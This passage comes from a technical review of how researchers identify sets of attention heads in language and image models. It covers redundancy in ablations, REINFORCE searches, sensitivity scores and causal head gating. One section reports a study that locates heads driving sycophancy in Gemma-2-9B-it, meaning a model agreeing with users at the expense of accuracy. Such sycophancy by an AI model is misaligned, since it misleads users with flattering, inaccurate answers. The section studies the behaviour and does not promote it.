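The previous-token head passes on information about the preceding token, which induction heads need. Removing it does almost no damage, and removing the 24 other heads does only a little. Removing all 25 together does nearly five times as much damage as the two separate removals combined. This is strong evidence of redundancy, probably because some of the 24 heads can do what the previous-token head does. A list based on single removals would not have shown that head's importance.

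The same 30 heads give the opposite result when they are split into the induction heads and the remaining 25. Removing each part separately causes losses of 60.8% and 72.9%, which add up to 133.7%, but removing all 30 heads causes a loss of only 94.7%. Once most of the copying is gone, little is left to lose, and heads that supply information to the induction heads are part of the same process. A single number for how much these heads interact would therefore hide both effects.

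Richard Wang found similar groups in other models. In GPT-2 medium, removing the five strongest induction heads did only 4.7% damage, removing the other 42 heads in the group did 75.4%, and removing all 47 did 93.4%. In Pythia-160M, removing the whole group did slightly less damage (86.2%) than removing all of it except its three induction heads (92.1%). In the larger models, the groups are too big to show much about particular heads. Pythia-2.8B's group has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing the same number of random heads from outside the group did 63.5% damage, so he treats that result as a caveat and not as evidence.

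These experiments test exact copying of random tokens, which depends on induction heads much more than example-based tasks do. They show that heads with tiny individual effects can have a large effect together, but function-vector heads may be less redundant than these.

### Pairs of heads in a study of sycophancy

Few researchers have measured pairs of heads directly. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, did so for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from Google, to adopt personas that agree to keep harmony, win approval, or avoid conflict. They then removed heads and measured the change in the model's next-token predictions using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

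The results cover six pairs of heads, all for the harmony-seeking persona. Each result is the change from both heads together divided by the sum of the changes from each head alone.

| Heads (layer, number) | Joint change | Sum of separate changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.74 |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.51 |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1.43 |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.28 |
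| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.24 |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.16 |

Jain and colleagues call pairs with ratios above 1 synergistic and pairs with ratios below 1 redundant, and they describe the redundant pairs as backup heads that can substitute for each other. But these results come from removing heads, and if two heads can substitute for each other, removing them together should do more damage than removing them separately. Richard Wang uses "redundancy" for exactly that case, so the two papers use the term in opposite ways.

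The ratios may not reflect interactions at all, because KL divergence doesn't add up even when the underlying effects do. Suppose removing head *i* shifts the logits by a small vector $\delta_i$. The KL divergence is then approximately half the variance of the shift, weighting each token by its probability. If the shifts of two heads simply add, the joint divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}_{ij} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(\delta_i + \delta_j) = \mathrm{KL}_i + \mathrm{KL}_j + \operatorname{Cov}(\delta_i, \delta_j)$$

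Two heads that shift the logits in exactly the same way would have a ratio of 2, and two that shift them in exactly opposite ways would have a ratio of 0. All six measured ratios lie between these limits, so they could arise without any interaction between heads, if some pairs push the predictions in similar directions and others in opposite directions. Measuring the joint shift in the logits would settle whether the heads interact.

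Jain and colleagues also removed larger groups of heads. Removing the six highest-priority heads together produced only 0.17 to 0.24 times the sum of their individual changes, depending on the persona. For the top ten, the ratio was 0.96 to 1.48. For the harmony-seeking persona, it rose from 0.18 to 0.96, so the ten heads appeared almost perfectly additive even though a closely related group of six was far from additive. Removing the top ten had a small effect, changing the predictions only 1.6% to 4.4% as much as disabling the full layer.

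### Noisy ranks and stable lists

If several heads do similar work, small differences between prompts could decide which ranks highest. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ranked the 448 heads of Qwen3-1.7B by how much the model depends on them to find a fact in a long text. They replaced each head's output with its output on a text containing a different answer, and held the later attention outputs fixed so that other heads couldn't compensate. When they changed the length of the text, the top 32 heads stayed largely the same but their order shifted. Tan and colleagues consider the noise in the ranks consistent with redundancy, though they didn't test that explanation by removing pairs of heads.

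The list was still useful. Removing the top few heads, about 1% of the total, cut retrieval accuracy from nearly perfect to a small fraction, while removing the same number of random heads had little effect. As in Yin and Steinhardt's result, scoring heads one at a time identified a group that the model could not easily replace.

But the top-ranked heads were not always the best set. Tan and colleagues used the ranking to decide which heads should keep ordinary attention, converted the others to a more efficient kind, and retrained the model. When one head in eight kept ordinary attention, they compared the strict top of the ranking with a set that had to include at least one head from every layer. The second set left out some higher-ranked heads, yet it raised accuracy on simple retrieval from 81.4% to 88.7%. On texts longer than the original model was built to handle, accuracy rose from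 58.1% to 81.0%. When one head in four kept ordinary attention, the requirement made much less difference. Accuracy on simple retrieval fell from 98.7% to 96.3%, and accuracy on the longer texts rose from 81.7% to 83.9%. These results show that when only a few heads can be kept, considering how they fit together as a set can clearly beat taking the highest individual scores. They don't measure how the original heads interact, because the model was retrained each time.

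## Searching over sets by random sampling

Hojel and colleagues search over sets of heads without testing every set. They draw sets at random, measure how well the model performs with each one, and make the heads in the sets that performed well more likely to be drawn.

The method was developed for MAE-VQGAN, an image model whose prompt is a two-by-two grid of images. The top row holds an example input and its output, and the bottom row holds a new image and a blank for the model to fill in. In segmentation, for example, the output is a mask that marks the main object. The aim is to replace the example with average head outputs, so that the model performs the task given only the new image.

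### How the search works

As with a function vector, the experimenter first averages every head's output over prompts that demonstrate the task. The model doesn't process an image one token at a time, so no single token plays the role of the last token in a text prompt. A "position" is therefore a head together with the tokens at which the average replaces its output. The search then repeats four steps:

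1. Give each position *i* an adjustable number $\theta_i$, which sets its probability of being chosen, $p_i = \sigma(\theta_i) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_i})$.
2. Draw a set *S* by including or excluding each position at random, according to its own probability.
3. Run the model on a new image with the task averages in place at the chosen positions, and measure the loss, $\ell(S)$, which is the error in the model's output.
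4. After many draws, raise $\theta_i$ for positions that tend to appear in low-loss sets and lower it for the others.

The search tries to minimise the expected loss over random sets. Ordinary gradient descent can't do this directly, because a position is either in the set or out of it and the loss has no slope between the two. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets around this by adjusting the probabilities. Let $\alpha_i$ be 1 if the draw includes position *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The gradient is then

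$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(S)\,(\alpha_i - p_i)\big]$$

The factor $\alpha_i - p_i$ is the derivative of the log-probability of the drawn set. It is positive when the draw includes the position and negative when it doesn't. The experimenter estimates the right-hand side by averaging over the draws, which takes only forward passes of the model.

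### One update by hand

Take heads A, C and D from the four-head example, where A is worth 0.20 alone, and C and D are worth 0.02 each alone but 0.40 together. Let the loss be 1 minus the gain, and start every head at $\theta = 0$, a probability of 0.5. Suppose the first four draws are these:

| Set drawn | Loss | Loss minus the mean (0.785) |
|---|---|---|
| A, C and D | 0.40 | −0.385 |
| C | 0.98 | +0.195 |
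| A and C | 0.78 | −0.005 |
| D | 0.98 | +0.195 |

With probabilities of 0.5, each loss counts with a factor of +0.5 for a head in the set and −0.5 for a head outside it. The estimate for A is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(0.5 \times 0.40 - 0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.78 - 0.5 \times 0.98) \approx -0.098$$

The search moves against the gradient, so with a step size of 1 it raises $\theta_A$ to 0.098 and the probability of A to 0.524.

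The same calculation for C gives +0.148, which lowers its probability to 0.463, even though C never does harm and belongs to the best set. This happens because C was, by chance, in three of the four draws and every loss is positive, so the calculation for C has more positive terms than negative ones.

Subtracting a baseline equal to a typical loss from the loss of every draw fixes most of this, because good sets then count as negative and bad ones as positive. The expected gradient stays the same because $\alpha_i - p_i$ averages to zero, and so does any constant times it. The last column below is the exact gradient, calculated by going through all eight possible sets.

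| Head | Estimate without a baseline | Estimate with a baseline | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.098 | −0.098 | −0.050 |
| C | +0.148 | −0.049 | −0.050 |
| D | −0.048 | −0.048 | −0.050 |

With the baseline, all three heads move in the right direction. Using the mean of the same four draws as the baseline shrinks the estimates by a quarter on average, because it compares each draw partly with itself. With 32 draws, the shrinkage is only 3%. Hojel and colleagues describe the method without a baseline, so it probably needs more draws than it would with one.

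### Credit in the company of other heads

The gradient can also be written as

$$p_i(1-p_i)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell \mid i \in S\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell \mid i \notin S\big]\Big)$$

The bracket compares sets that include the head with sets that don't, while the other heads vary at random. The AIE makes the same comparison with no other head restored. In the full four-head example, where A and B duplicate each other, the two measures give different rankings:

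| Head | Gain alone | Average gain, others drawn with probability 0.27 | Average gain, others drawn with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.154 | 0.115 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.134 | 0.095 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.117 | 0.200 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.117 | 0.200 |

Head C is worth a tenth as much as A when scored alone, but nearly twice as much when the other heads are present half the time. Raising the probability of D makes C more valuable, and raising the probability of C then makes D more valuable. A greedy search from an empty set would miss this interaction.

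Larger groups are harder to find. If a head is useful only alongside four particular others, and each of those has a probability of 0.27, all four are present in only about one draw in 200. Another problem is that the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ shrinks towards zero as a probability approaches 0 or 1, so a head recovers slowly after a run of unlucky draws has pushed its probability close to zero.

Each draw is a noisy measure of any one position's effect, because the loss reflects the whole set and the position is a small part of it. Suppose including a position changes the loss by 0.001, while the loss varies between random sets with a standard deviation of 0.05 (both figures are invented). With 320 draws and a probability of 0.27, the standard error of the position's estimated effect is about 0.006, six times the effect itself. Averaging over 600 such batches would reduce it to about 0.0003. A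 single update is therefore mostly noise, and the search relies on the errors cancelling over hundreds of updates.

### Settings and cost

MAE-VQGAN has 512 attention heads in 32 layers. The 24 encoder layers read the image, and the eight decoder layers produce the output. Hojel and colleagues grouped each head's tokens into the query image, the blank area (which only the decoder processes) and one summary token. This gives 1,152 positions, each a head paired with one token group. They started every $\theta_i$ at −1, which gives each position a 0.27 probability of being included, so the first sets contained about 310 positions each.

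Each step of the search drew 32 sets of heads for each of ten training images, which took 320 runs of the model. The search ran for 600 steps, or 192,000 runs per task. A checkpoint was saved every 50 steps, and the final set was drawn from the probabilities in the checkpoint that did best on held-out images.

Scoring the 1,152 positions one at a time on the same ten images would take 11,520 runs, about a seventeenth as many as the search. But the number of runs in the search doesn't depend on the number of positions. In another version, Hojel and colleagues treated every token separately, which gives about 32,000 positions. Scoring those one at a time would take about 320,000 runs, more than the search. With more positions, though, the search's estimate for each one is noisier.

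### Greedy random search

Hojel and colleagues compared this method with a simpler one that also tests whole sets. The simpler method first scores each position by how much its output varies between tasks relative to within a task, and keeps the 17 layers with the highest total scores. It then draws 100 random sets from those layers, including each position with probability 0.3, and keeps the best set. Finally, it goes through the layers from highest to lowest score. In each layer, it tries switching each position on or off and keeps the best switch if it improves the result. It stops when a full pass changes nothing or after 10,000 iterations.

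This method is less likely to miss complementary heads than a greedy search that starts from an empty set, because it starts from random sets. Any given pair will be in about nine of the 100 starting sets. The method can also remove a position that has become redundant. But it changes only one position at a time, so it can get stuck when an improvement requires two changes at once.

The scores are useful mainly for narrowing the search. Segmentation fell from 0.320 to 0.150 on the measure described below when Hojel and colleagues skipped the search and used the highest-scoring positions, and to 0.090 when they searched in randomly chosen layers.

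### Results on images

The segmentation score is the area where the predicted and true masks overlap divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is perfect. The other three tasks are brightening a dark image, colouring a grey one and filling in a missing square. Their scores measure error, so lower is better.

| Method | Segmentation (higher is better) | Brightening | Colouring | Filling in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
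| Original model with one example | 0.338 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.550 |
| Positions scored one at a time | 0.230 | 0.825 | 0.895 | 1.750 |
| Greedy random search | 0.320 | 0.600 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
| Random sampling with REINFORCE | 0.353 | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.480 |

Random sampling did best on all four tasks. On segmentation, it beat scoring heads one at a time by at least 0.10 on each of the four groups of test images. Its lead over the original model is less impressive, because the search used ten labelled images and the original model received only one example at a time.

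The lead over greedy random search is also smaller than it looks. The segmentation score of 0.353 seems to come from the version that treats every token separately. With the 1,152 grouped positions that greedy random search also used, random sampling scored 0.338. For brightening and filling in, the table's best scores come from the grouped version, so the last row shows the better version's score for each task. When one set of positions was used for all the tasks, random sampling and greedy random search scored 0.325 and 0.323 on segmentation, although random sampling led more clearly on colouring (0.502 against 0.568).

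The comparison with one-at-a-time scoring has a different weakness, which is that Hojel and colleagues always used the top 25% of positions, while the search could select any number. Other experiments with function vectors have found that using too many heads can undo the benefit of good ones, so a tuned cut-off might have narrowed the gap. The scores themselves also seem to have been poor. For filling in, a list based on all the tasks gave a smaller error than the list made for that task (1.225 against 1.750). For segmentation, the list based on all the tasks scored 0.150, below the 0.170 from random positions.

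The search did much worse when it had to replace a head's output at all the tokens or none, rather than at only some of them. Segmentation averaged about 0.245, and the error for brightening rose from 0.458 to 0.942. This is probably because some of these outputs carry information about the new image, and replacing them with an average over other images erases it. Replacing a head's output only in the blank area avoids this problem.

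Function vectors treat each head as a unit, but only at the last token, where less information about the query can be lost. The image results show that a search over sets can find much better positions than the top quarter of a one-at-a-time ranking, but they are therefore weaker evidence of how much such a search would improve the choice of whole heads in a language model.

### Llama 2 7B

Hojel and colleagues also tried the search on a language model, Llama 2 7B, with three tasks from the research on function vectors.

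| Method | Landmark to country | Present to past tense | Country to capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0% | 8.4% | 4.7% |
| Ten examples | 88.0% | 96.7% | 95.1% |
| Heads scored one at a time | 69.1% | 88.0% | 82.5% |
| Random sampling with REINFORCE | 86.3% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

The search gained 17, 10 and 13 points over one-at-a-time scoring and roughly matched a prompt with ten examples. However, Hojel and colleagues took the one-at-a-time accuracies from Todd and colleagues' reported results rather than running that method under the same conditions. Todd and colleagues' standard method is summed injection, while the search replaces each head's output in place. Changing only the injection method has raised accuracy by as much as 16 points in other models, so this difference could account for most of the gain.

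Other differences also make the comparison harder. Todd and colleagues fixed the number of heads in advance, and they normally count only questions that the model answers correctly with ten examples. The table's ten-example accuracies are below 100%, so the search was probably tested on a different set of questions. Todd and colleagues also show results for Llama 2 7B on six tasks that don't include landmarks, so the source of the 69.1% is unclear.

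A fair test would inject the highest-scoring heads in place and tune the number of heads on the same examples that the search uses. Until someone runs that test, these three results show that the search finds good sets of heads in a language model, but not that the sets are good because their heads were chosen together.

### Multimodal Task Vectors

*Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) applied the search to models that give written answers to questions about images. An image takes up many tokens, so only a few examples fit comfortably in a prompt. Averaging head outputs over many prompts is a way to use more examples than one prompt can hold.

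Their main change was to use separate prompts for computing the averages and for guiding the search. For questions about images, they averaged each head's output at the last token over 100 prompts with four examples each. They then searched for heads using 100 other questions without examples, the same format as the test questions. This avoids a problem with AIE scoring, which tests heads on a different kind of prompt from the one they are later used on.

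The search is much shorter than the one for images. It starts from random values of $\theta$ and makes one update per question, using 32 draws for each update, for a total of 3,200 runs. The loss depends on the probability of the first token of the correct answer. Huang and colleagues don't describe a baseline either.

They tested the method on VizWiz, a collection of photos taken by blind people with questions about them, and on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. These are the accuracies for Qwen-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba:

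| Method | VizWiz | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 35.2% | 58.6% |
| Eight examples in the prompt | 44.3% | 61.5% |
| Function vector | 36.4% | 59.0% |
| Search set up as for image models | 37.0% | 58.9% |
| Multimodal Task Vectors | 45.6% | 62.0% |

The gains on VizWiz were larger in other models. Accuracy rose from 31.3% to 52.5% in Idefics2 and from 28.0% to 55.2% in VILA-1.5-8B. Both final accuracies were well above those with eight examples in the prompt.

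Huang and colleagues put the earlier methods at a disadvantage in the table, which seems to favour Multimodal Task Vectors strongly over both. They added the function vector at layer 20, which they describe as the recommended layer for Llama models, without trying other layers. But 20 was the number of *heads* that Todd and colleagues used for Llama 2 7B, and they added the sum of those heads' outputs at layer 11. Layer 20 of 32 is close to the depth at which function vectors usually stop working. It may still suit Qwen-VL, since the best layer varies between models, but nobody checked whether it does.

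The version with the image-model settings used the same kind of search, so its low score isn't evidence against searching over sets. It used prompts with a single example and ran for only ten iterations. With the optimiser and learning rate from the image experiments, ten updates could raise a probability from 0.27 to about 0.5 at most, so the final set would still have been largely random. The gap between 37.0% and 45.6% is therefore mainly evidence that the search needs enough updates and suitable prompts.

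Another experiment suggests that most of the benefit comes from choosing the heads rather than from averaging over many examples. When Huang and colleagues took the head outputs from a single prompt with four examples, VILA-1.5-8B reached 57.4% on VizWiz, slightly more than with 100 prompts. An ordinary prompt with four examples gave 39.3%. The search still used its 100 labelled questions in this test, so it is partly a light form of training that turns each head on or off. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen-VL on the same number of examples reached 62.0% on VizWiz but cut its accuracy on OK-VQA to 25.1%. In contrast, heads chosen on VizWiz raised VILA-1.5-8B's accuracy on OK-VQA from 32.8% to 38.3% when the averages came from OK-VQA, compared with 40.6% for heads chosen on OK-VQA itself.

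The method also works on text alone. In Llama 3 8B, it reached 76.7% on English-to-Spanish translation and 61.7% on antonyms, compared with 68.5% and 57.6% for a prompt with 400 examples. These are typical function-vector tasks, but the experiment did not compare the method with choosing heads one at a time.

### Choosing positions by sensitivity

In *Where and What Matters*, Ma, Gou and colleagues (2025) argue that random sampling is a poor way to choose heads. When they repeated the search from Multimodal Task Vectors, it picked different heads each time, including some that had little or no effect on the model's answers.

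This can happen because of the update rule. A head with no effect has an expected gradient of zero, so its probability only drifts, and the final random draw includes or excludes it by chance. Redundant heads add to the problem because the search can succeed with any one of them. Neither problem necessarily harms accuracy. Across five random seeds, Huang and colleagues found a standard deviation of only 0.7 points on VizWiz. The chosen set can therefore work consistently even if it doesn't reliably show which heads carry the task.

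Ma and colleagues replaced the search over heads with a score. For each head, they measured how far its output moves when the prompt includes examples:

$$\bar\Delta_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\lVert a_h(\text{query } t \text{ with examples}) - a_h(\text{query } t \text{ alone}) \big\rVert$$

They kept the heads with the largest average change, 64 in their standard setup. This score is similar to one based on how far a head's output is from its typical output, and it also doesn't measure whether the head affects the answer. It is computed for each head separately, so this step doesn't select heads jointly.

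Ma and colleagues instead used REINFORCE to choose which vector to insert at each head. A single average can blur together several distinct kinds of output, so they sorted each head's outputs into 16 clusters and used the cluster centres as candidates. Each head has its own probabilities over its 16 candidates. The search draws one candidate per head, measures the loss, and raises the probabilities of candidates that appear in low-loss combinations. It searches over all heads jointly, with 16⁶⁴ possible combinations. As a baseline, they subtract a running average from the reward (the negative of the loss), then divide by the reward's running standard deviation. At the end, they take the most probable candidate for each head.

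| Dataset | Qwen-VL-7B: Multimodal Task Vectors | Qwen-VL-7B: sensitivity method | Idefics2-8B: Multimodal Task Vectors | Idefics2-8B: sensitivity method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz | 45.6% | 58.3% | 52.5% | 60.6% |
| OK-VQA | 60.5% | 61.9% | 53.0% | 54.1% |
| Textures | 76.5% | 80.5% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Flowers | 78.1% | 81.5% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| Birds | 80.0% | 82.3% | 89.8% | 90.2% |

The sensitivity method did better in every row, though only the improvement on VizWiz is large. Huang and colleagues reported 62.0% for Qwen-VL on OK-VQA in their own paper, which would erase the difference there. The two papers' results for function vectors differ even more. For Qwen-VL on VizWiz, Ma and colleagues report 40.5% and Huang and colleagues 36.4%, but on OK-VQA Ma and colleagues report the lower figure, 52.8% compared with 59.0%. Differences of a few points between methods could easily come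 from the experimental setup.

The large gap on VizWiz also depends on which examples are used. When each team used an algorithm to select good examples, Multimodal Task Vectors rose to 58.1% and the sensitivity method to 61.9%, narrowing the gap from 12.7 points to 3.8.

Ma and colleagues report that choosing positions took 88 seconds, compared with 6,000 seconds for the search in Multimodal Task Vectors, a saving of 98.5%. The 88 seconds cover only the sensitivity scores. The REINFORCE search for the vectors comes afterwards, so the percentage saved in total time must be smaller.

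One follow-up experiment used the sensitivity ranking alone, without choosing among clusters. Accuracy on VizWiz rose to 49.2% as they added heads, then fell sharply beyond about 300 heads, nearly a third of the total. This ranking doesn't use the answer, yet it did slightly better than a search over whole sets, which reached 45.6%. They picked the best number of heads from the accuracy curve on VizWiz itself, which inflates the 49.2%, but the result is still evidence against the idea that a joint search always finds better heads. Choosing among clusters added another 9.1 points, so choosing what to insert can matter about as much as choosing where to insert it.

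### Newer uses and alternatives

*Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Ngong, Reza and Near, 2026) builds on Multimodal Task Vectors to protect sensitive examples such as medical images. The method limits how much any group of examples can contribute to the averages, then adds random noise, so that nobody can tell from the model's answers whether a particular example was used. The search for heads takes two to five hours on data-centre chips.

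The selected heads can also leak information about the labelled examples the search learns from. When no public data are available for the search, Ngong and colleagues draw 2,000 sets from the learned probabilities, keep the 12 that occur most often, and choose among them with a procedure that adds noise to each set's score. This relies on the learned probabilities being very close to 0 or 1. If each of Qwen-VL's 1,024 heads still had a 1% chance of differing from its most likely state, the most likely set would come up about once in 30,000 draws, and the 12 most frequent sets would be close to arbitrary.

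Ngong and colleagues' results without privacy protection are a useful check on the original method. Multimodal Task Vectors reached 54.6% on VizWiz with Qwen-VL, nine points above the original figure, with eight examples per prompt instead of four. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in images, it scored 4.5 points lower than using no examples. On flowers, the version with limits and noise reached 96.2%, and the unprotected version reached 76.8%. Noise shouldn't help this much if the original combination of heads and averages is close to the best available. Ngong and colleagues attribute the difference to a weak baseline on these classification tasks.

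Any search over many sets can also find something that works by chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patches several heads in sequence to recover the advantage that a model gains from reasoning step by step on arithmetic problems. As a control for chance, it also inserts random activations instead of real ones. The selected heads then recovered −0.3% of that advantage on average, or essentially nothing. Under two different measures of success, the sets selected with random activations shared fewer than two heads on average. The same control would be useful in a search for function-vector heads, to measure how much of the gain comes from having many sets to choose from.

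*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) objects that the earlier methods need a new search over heads for every task and can insert only vectors taken from examples. Instead of searching, it trains two vectors directly on correct answers and adds them before the language model's first layer, so they can influence attention in every layer.

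## Learning a gate or weight for every head

A random search has to run the model on thousands of sets of heads because each head is either in or out, so the loss has no gradient with respect to that choice. Gates provide one by multiplying each head's output by a number between 0 and 1. Gradient descent then adjusts these numbers for all the heads at once.

### How gates turn selection into optimisation

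For removal, the gate $g_h$ scales a head's output in a working prompt anywhere between its full value and zero:

$$a_h \leftarrow g_h\, a_h, \qquad 0 \le g_h \le 1$$

For restoration, the gate mixes the head's own output with its average from working prompts, as in the formula from Park and colleagues. In both cases the experimenter leaves the model's weights alone and minimises

$$\text{task loss}(g) + \lambda \sum_h g_h$$

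where λ sets how much a head must help to be worth keeping. One backward pass through the model gives the slope of the loss for every gate, at about twice the cost of a forward pass. An update therefore takes about as much computation for 400 heads as for ten.

Each slope depends on the other gates. Take two heads with single values $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ and interaction $I$. A simple formula for their gain is

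$$v(g_1, g_2) = v(1)\, g_1 + v(2)\, g_2 + I\, g_1 g_2$$

This is exact if each gate is the probability of including the head and the gain is an average over random draws. With partly scaled outputs it is only a guide, because later layers may respond to half an output in some other way. Under this formula, gradient descent moves $g_1$ upwards at a rate proportional to

$$v(1) + I\, g_2 - \lambda$$

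This is the head's individual score minus the penalty when the other gate is closed. When the other gate is open, it is the change in score from adding the head to a set that already contains its partner, minus the penalty. The table applies the formula to the two interacting pairs from the four-head example, with λ = 0.05.

| Pair | Starting gates | First push on each gate | Where the gates end |
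|---|---|---|---|
| C and D (complementary) | 0.5 and 0.5 | +0.150 and +0.150 | Both open |
| C and D (complementary) | 0.05 and 0.05 | −0.012 and −0.012 | Both closed |
| A and B (redundant) | 0.5 and 0.5 | +0.065 and +0.045 | A open, B closed |
| A and B (redundant) | 0.4 and 0.6 | +0.048 and +0.062 | B open, A closed |

The method finds C and D when their gates start half open. But if both gates start below 0.083, neither head helps enough to outweigh the penalty for keeping its gate open, and both gates close. This is a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists. Starting with the gates mostly open avoids it.

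The penalty makes the method keep only one of the near-duplicates A and B. Without it, both gates would stay open, because B still adds 0.01 when A is present. Which head the method keeps depends partly on the gates' starting values. If B's gate starts more than about 0.12 above A's, the method keeps B, although A is worth slightly more. If the two heads were exact duplicates, the choice would depend only on the starting values and the noise in training.

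### Gates for pruning heads

The idea comes from attempts to make models smaller. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, gave every head of a translation model one gate, with the same value for every input. A plain gate can settle at 0.3, which doesn't say whether to keep the head. They therefore drew each gate at random from a range slightly wider than 0 to 1, and set values below 0 to exactly 0 and values above 1 to exactly 1. Training adjusts the distribution that the gate comes from. The penalty is

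$$\lambda \sum_h \big(1 - P(g_h = 0)\big)$$

which is λ times the expected number of heads that stay in use. The gates ended up almost completely open or almost completely closed.

Most of the heads could be removed with little effect on translation quality. But the rest of the model could retrain while the gates closed, as *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) points out. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) applied the same technique to English-to-French translation in GPT-Neo and BLOOM, two open language models. With λ = 0.01, the gates closed only about 10% of the heads. The share of heads that look dispensable is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the strength of the penalty and whether the remaining weights could adapt.

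### Causal Head Gating

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, use gates to find out what each head does for a task. Their gates scale a head's output towards zero on ordinary prompts, so the method tests removal. It needs only texts to predict, with no shuffled-label prompts, and takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. If *G* is the full set of gates, they minimise

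$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the text *y* after the prompt *x*. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ converts a gate between 0 and 1 back into an unbounded number, and a limit on that number's size keeps the term weak. This term gives every gate a small, steady push towards 1 if λ is positive and towards 0 if λ is negative. If a head makes no difference to the task, nothing counters this push, so the sign of λ determines which way its gate moves.

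Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with λ = 0. From that common starting point they fit them twice more, once with a push towards open ($G^+$) and once with a push towards closed ($G^-$). The two results determine each head's role:

| Role | Gate when pushed open | Gate when pushed closed | Score | Expected effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Performance falls |
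| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ | No change |

"Irrelevant" here means that the model doesn't need the head as long as the other heads stay in place. In the four-head example, a push of 0.02 towards closed would close B's gate and leave A's open, so B would count as irrelevant even though it could replace A nearly completely.

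Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, on mathematics, syntax and common-sense questions. They then switched heads on and off in order of their scores, leaving the other gates as in $G^+$. Removing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the correct text, removing irrelevant heads changed little, and removing interfering heads raised it. This confirms that the scores predict a head's effect when the other gates keep their fitted values, but it doesn't test the scores in the intact model.

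Other evidence also suggests that some heads interfere with a task. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* screened single heads in three models, then tested removing every combination of up to three of the ten best candidates. Removing the chosen combination raised accuracy on new questions in all 12 model-task pairs, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points.

### Several sufficient sets

For syntax and common sense, only about a quarter of the heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitation in an average fit, and more than 60% scored that high for irrelevance. Mathematics used more of the model, with 53% of heads facilitating. When Nam and colleagues repeated each fit with ten random seeds, however, the heads in these groups changed. These are the figures for Llama 3.1 8B:

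| Task | Facilitating in every fit | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in every fit | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% | 0.6% | 22.2% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% | 1.0% | 21.2% |

Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several sparse sets of heads, each sufficient for the task and with little overlap. The fits differ less than random choices would. If each fit had picked a quarter of the heads at random, about 94% of heads would have appeared at least once in ten fits, and almost none would have appeared every time. So there is a small core of heads that the fits consistently select, and a much larger group of heads that can substitute for one another.

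They also conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. The syntax results support this more directly than the changing membership does. The shares of heads that were facilitating at least once and interfering at least once add up to 127.7%, so at least 27.7% of the heads were both. A head with a fixed effect could move between facilitating and irrelevant depending on whether its duplicates were active, but it shouldn't switch from helping to harming. Some of the switches may still be noise, particularly if training stopped before the gates had settled.

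### Gates compared with AIE scores

Nam and colleagues also computed AIE scores in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, on six tasks from the original work on function vectors. Heads with an AIE more than three standard deviations above the mean had much higher facilitation scores than the rest. The test is lenient because it uses each head's highest score from ten fits, and most heads in the other experiments were facilitating in at least one of ten fits. They describe the AIE as precise but insensitive, since the heads it finds matter but it misses many others.

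Some of those other heads probably don't belong in a function vector. Gating tests whether the model needs a head for any part of the job, including reading the examples and producing the answer word. It also scales the head's output throughout the text, whereas a function vector uses only the output at the last token. A head could be essential for recalling that the opposite of "wet" is "dry" without carrying any information that the task is to give antonyms.

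A contrastive version of the method tries to separate these parts. It fits one set of gates that keeps performance on one kind of prompt (*R*, for retain) and destroys it on another (*F*, for forget):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \mathcal{L}(R) - \mathcal{L}(F), \qquad \lambda < 0$$

Both kinds of prompt pose the same task, one with ten examples and the other with a written instruction and a single example. The model must produce the answer word either way, so the gates should close mainly on heads that infer the task from one kind of prompt. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth.

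When the gates suppressed learning from examples, accuracy on the sixth task's ten-example prompts fell to zero. Performance with instructions held up well for three of the six tasks: capitals, translation into French and past tenses. When the gates suppressed instruction following instead, performance with examples held up for four. The separation was uneven for plurals. Suppressing instruction following cut accuracy from 98% to 0% with instructions and from 98% only to 92% with examples, but suppressing learning from examples also cut accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%.

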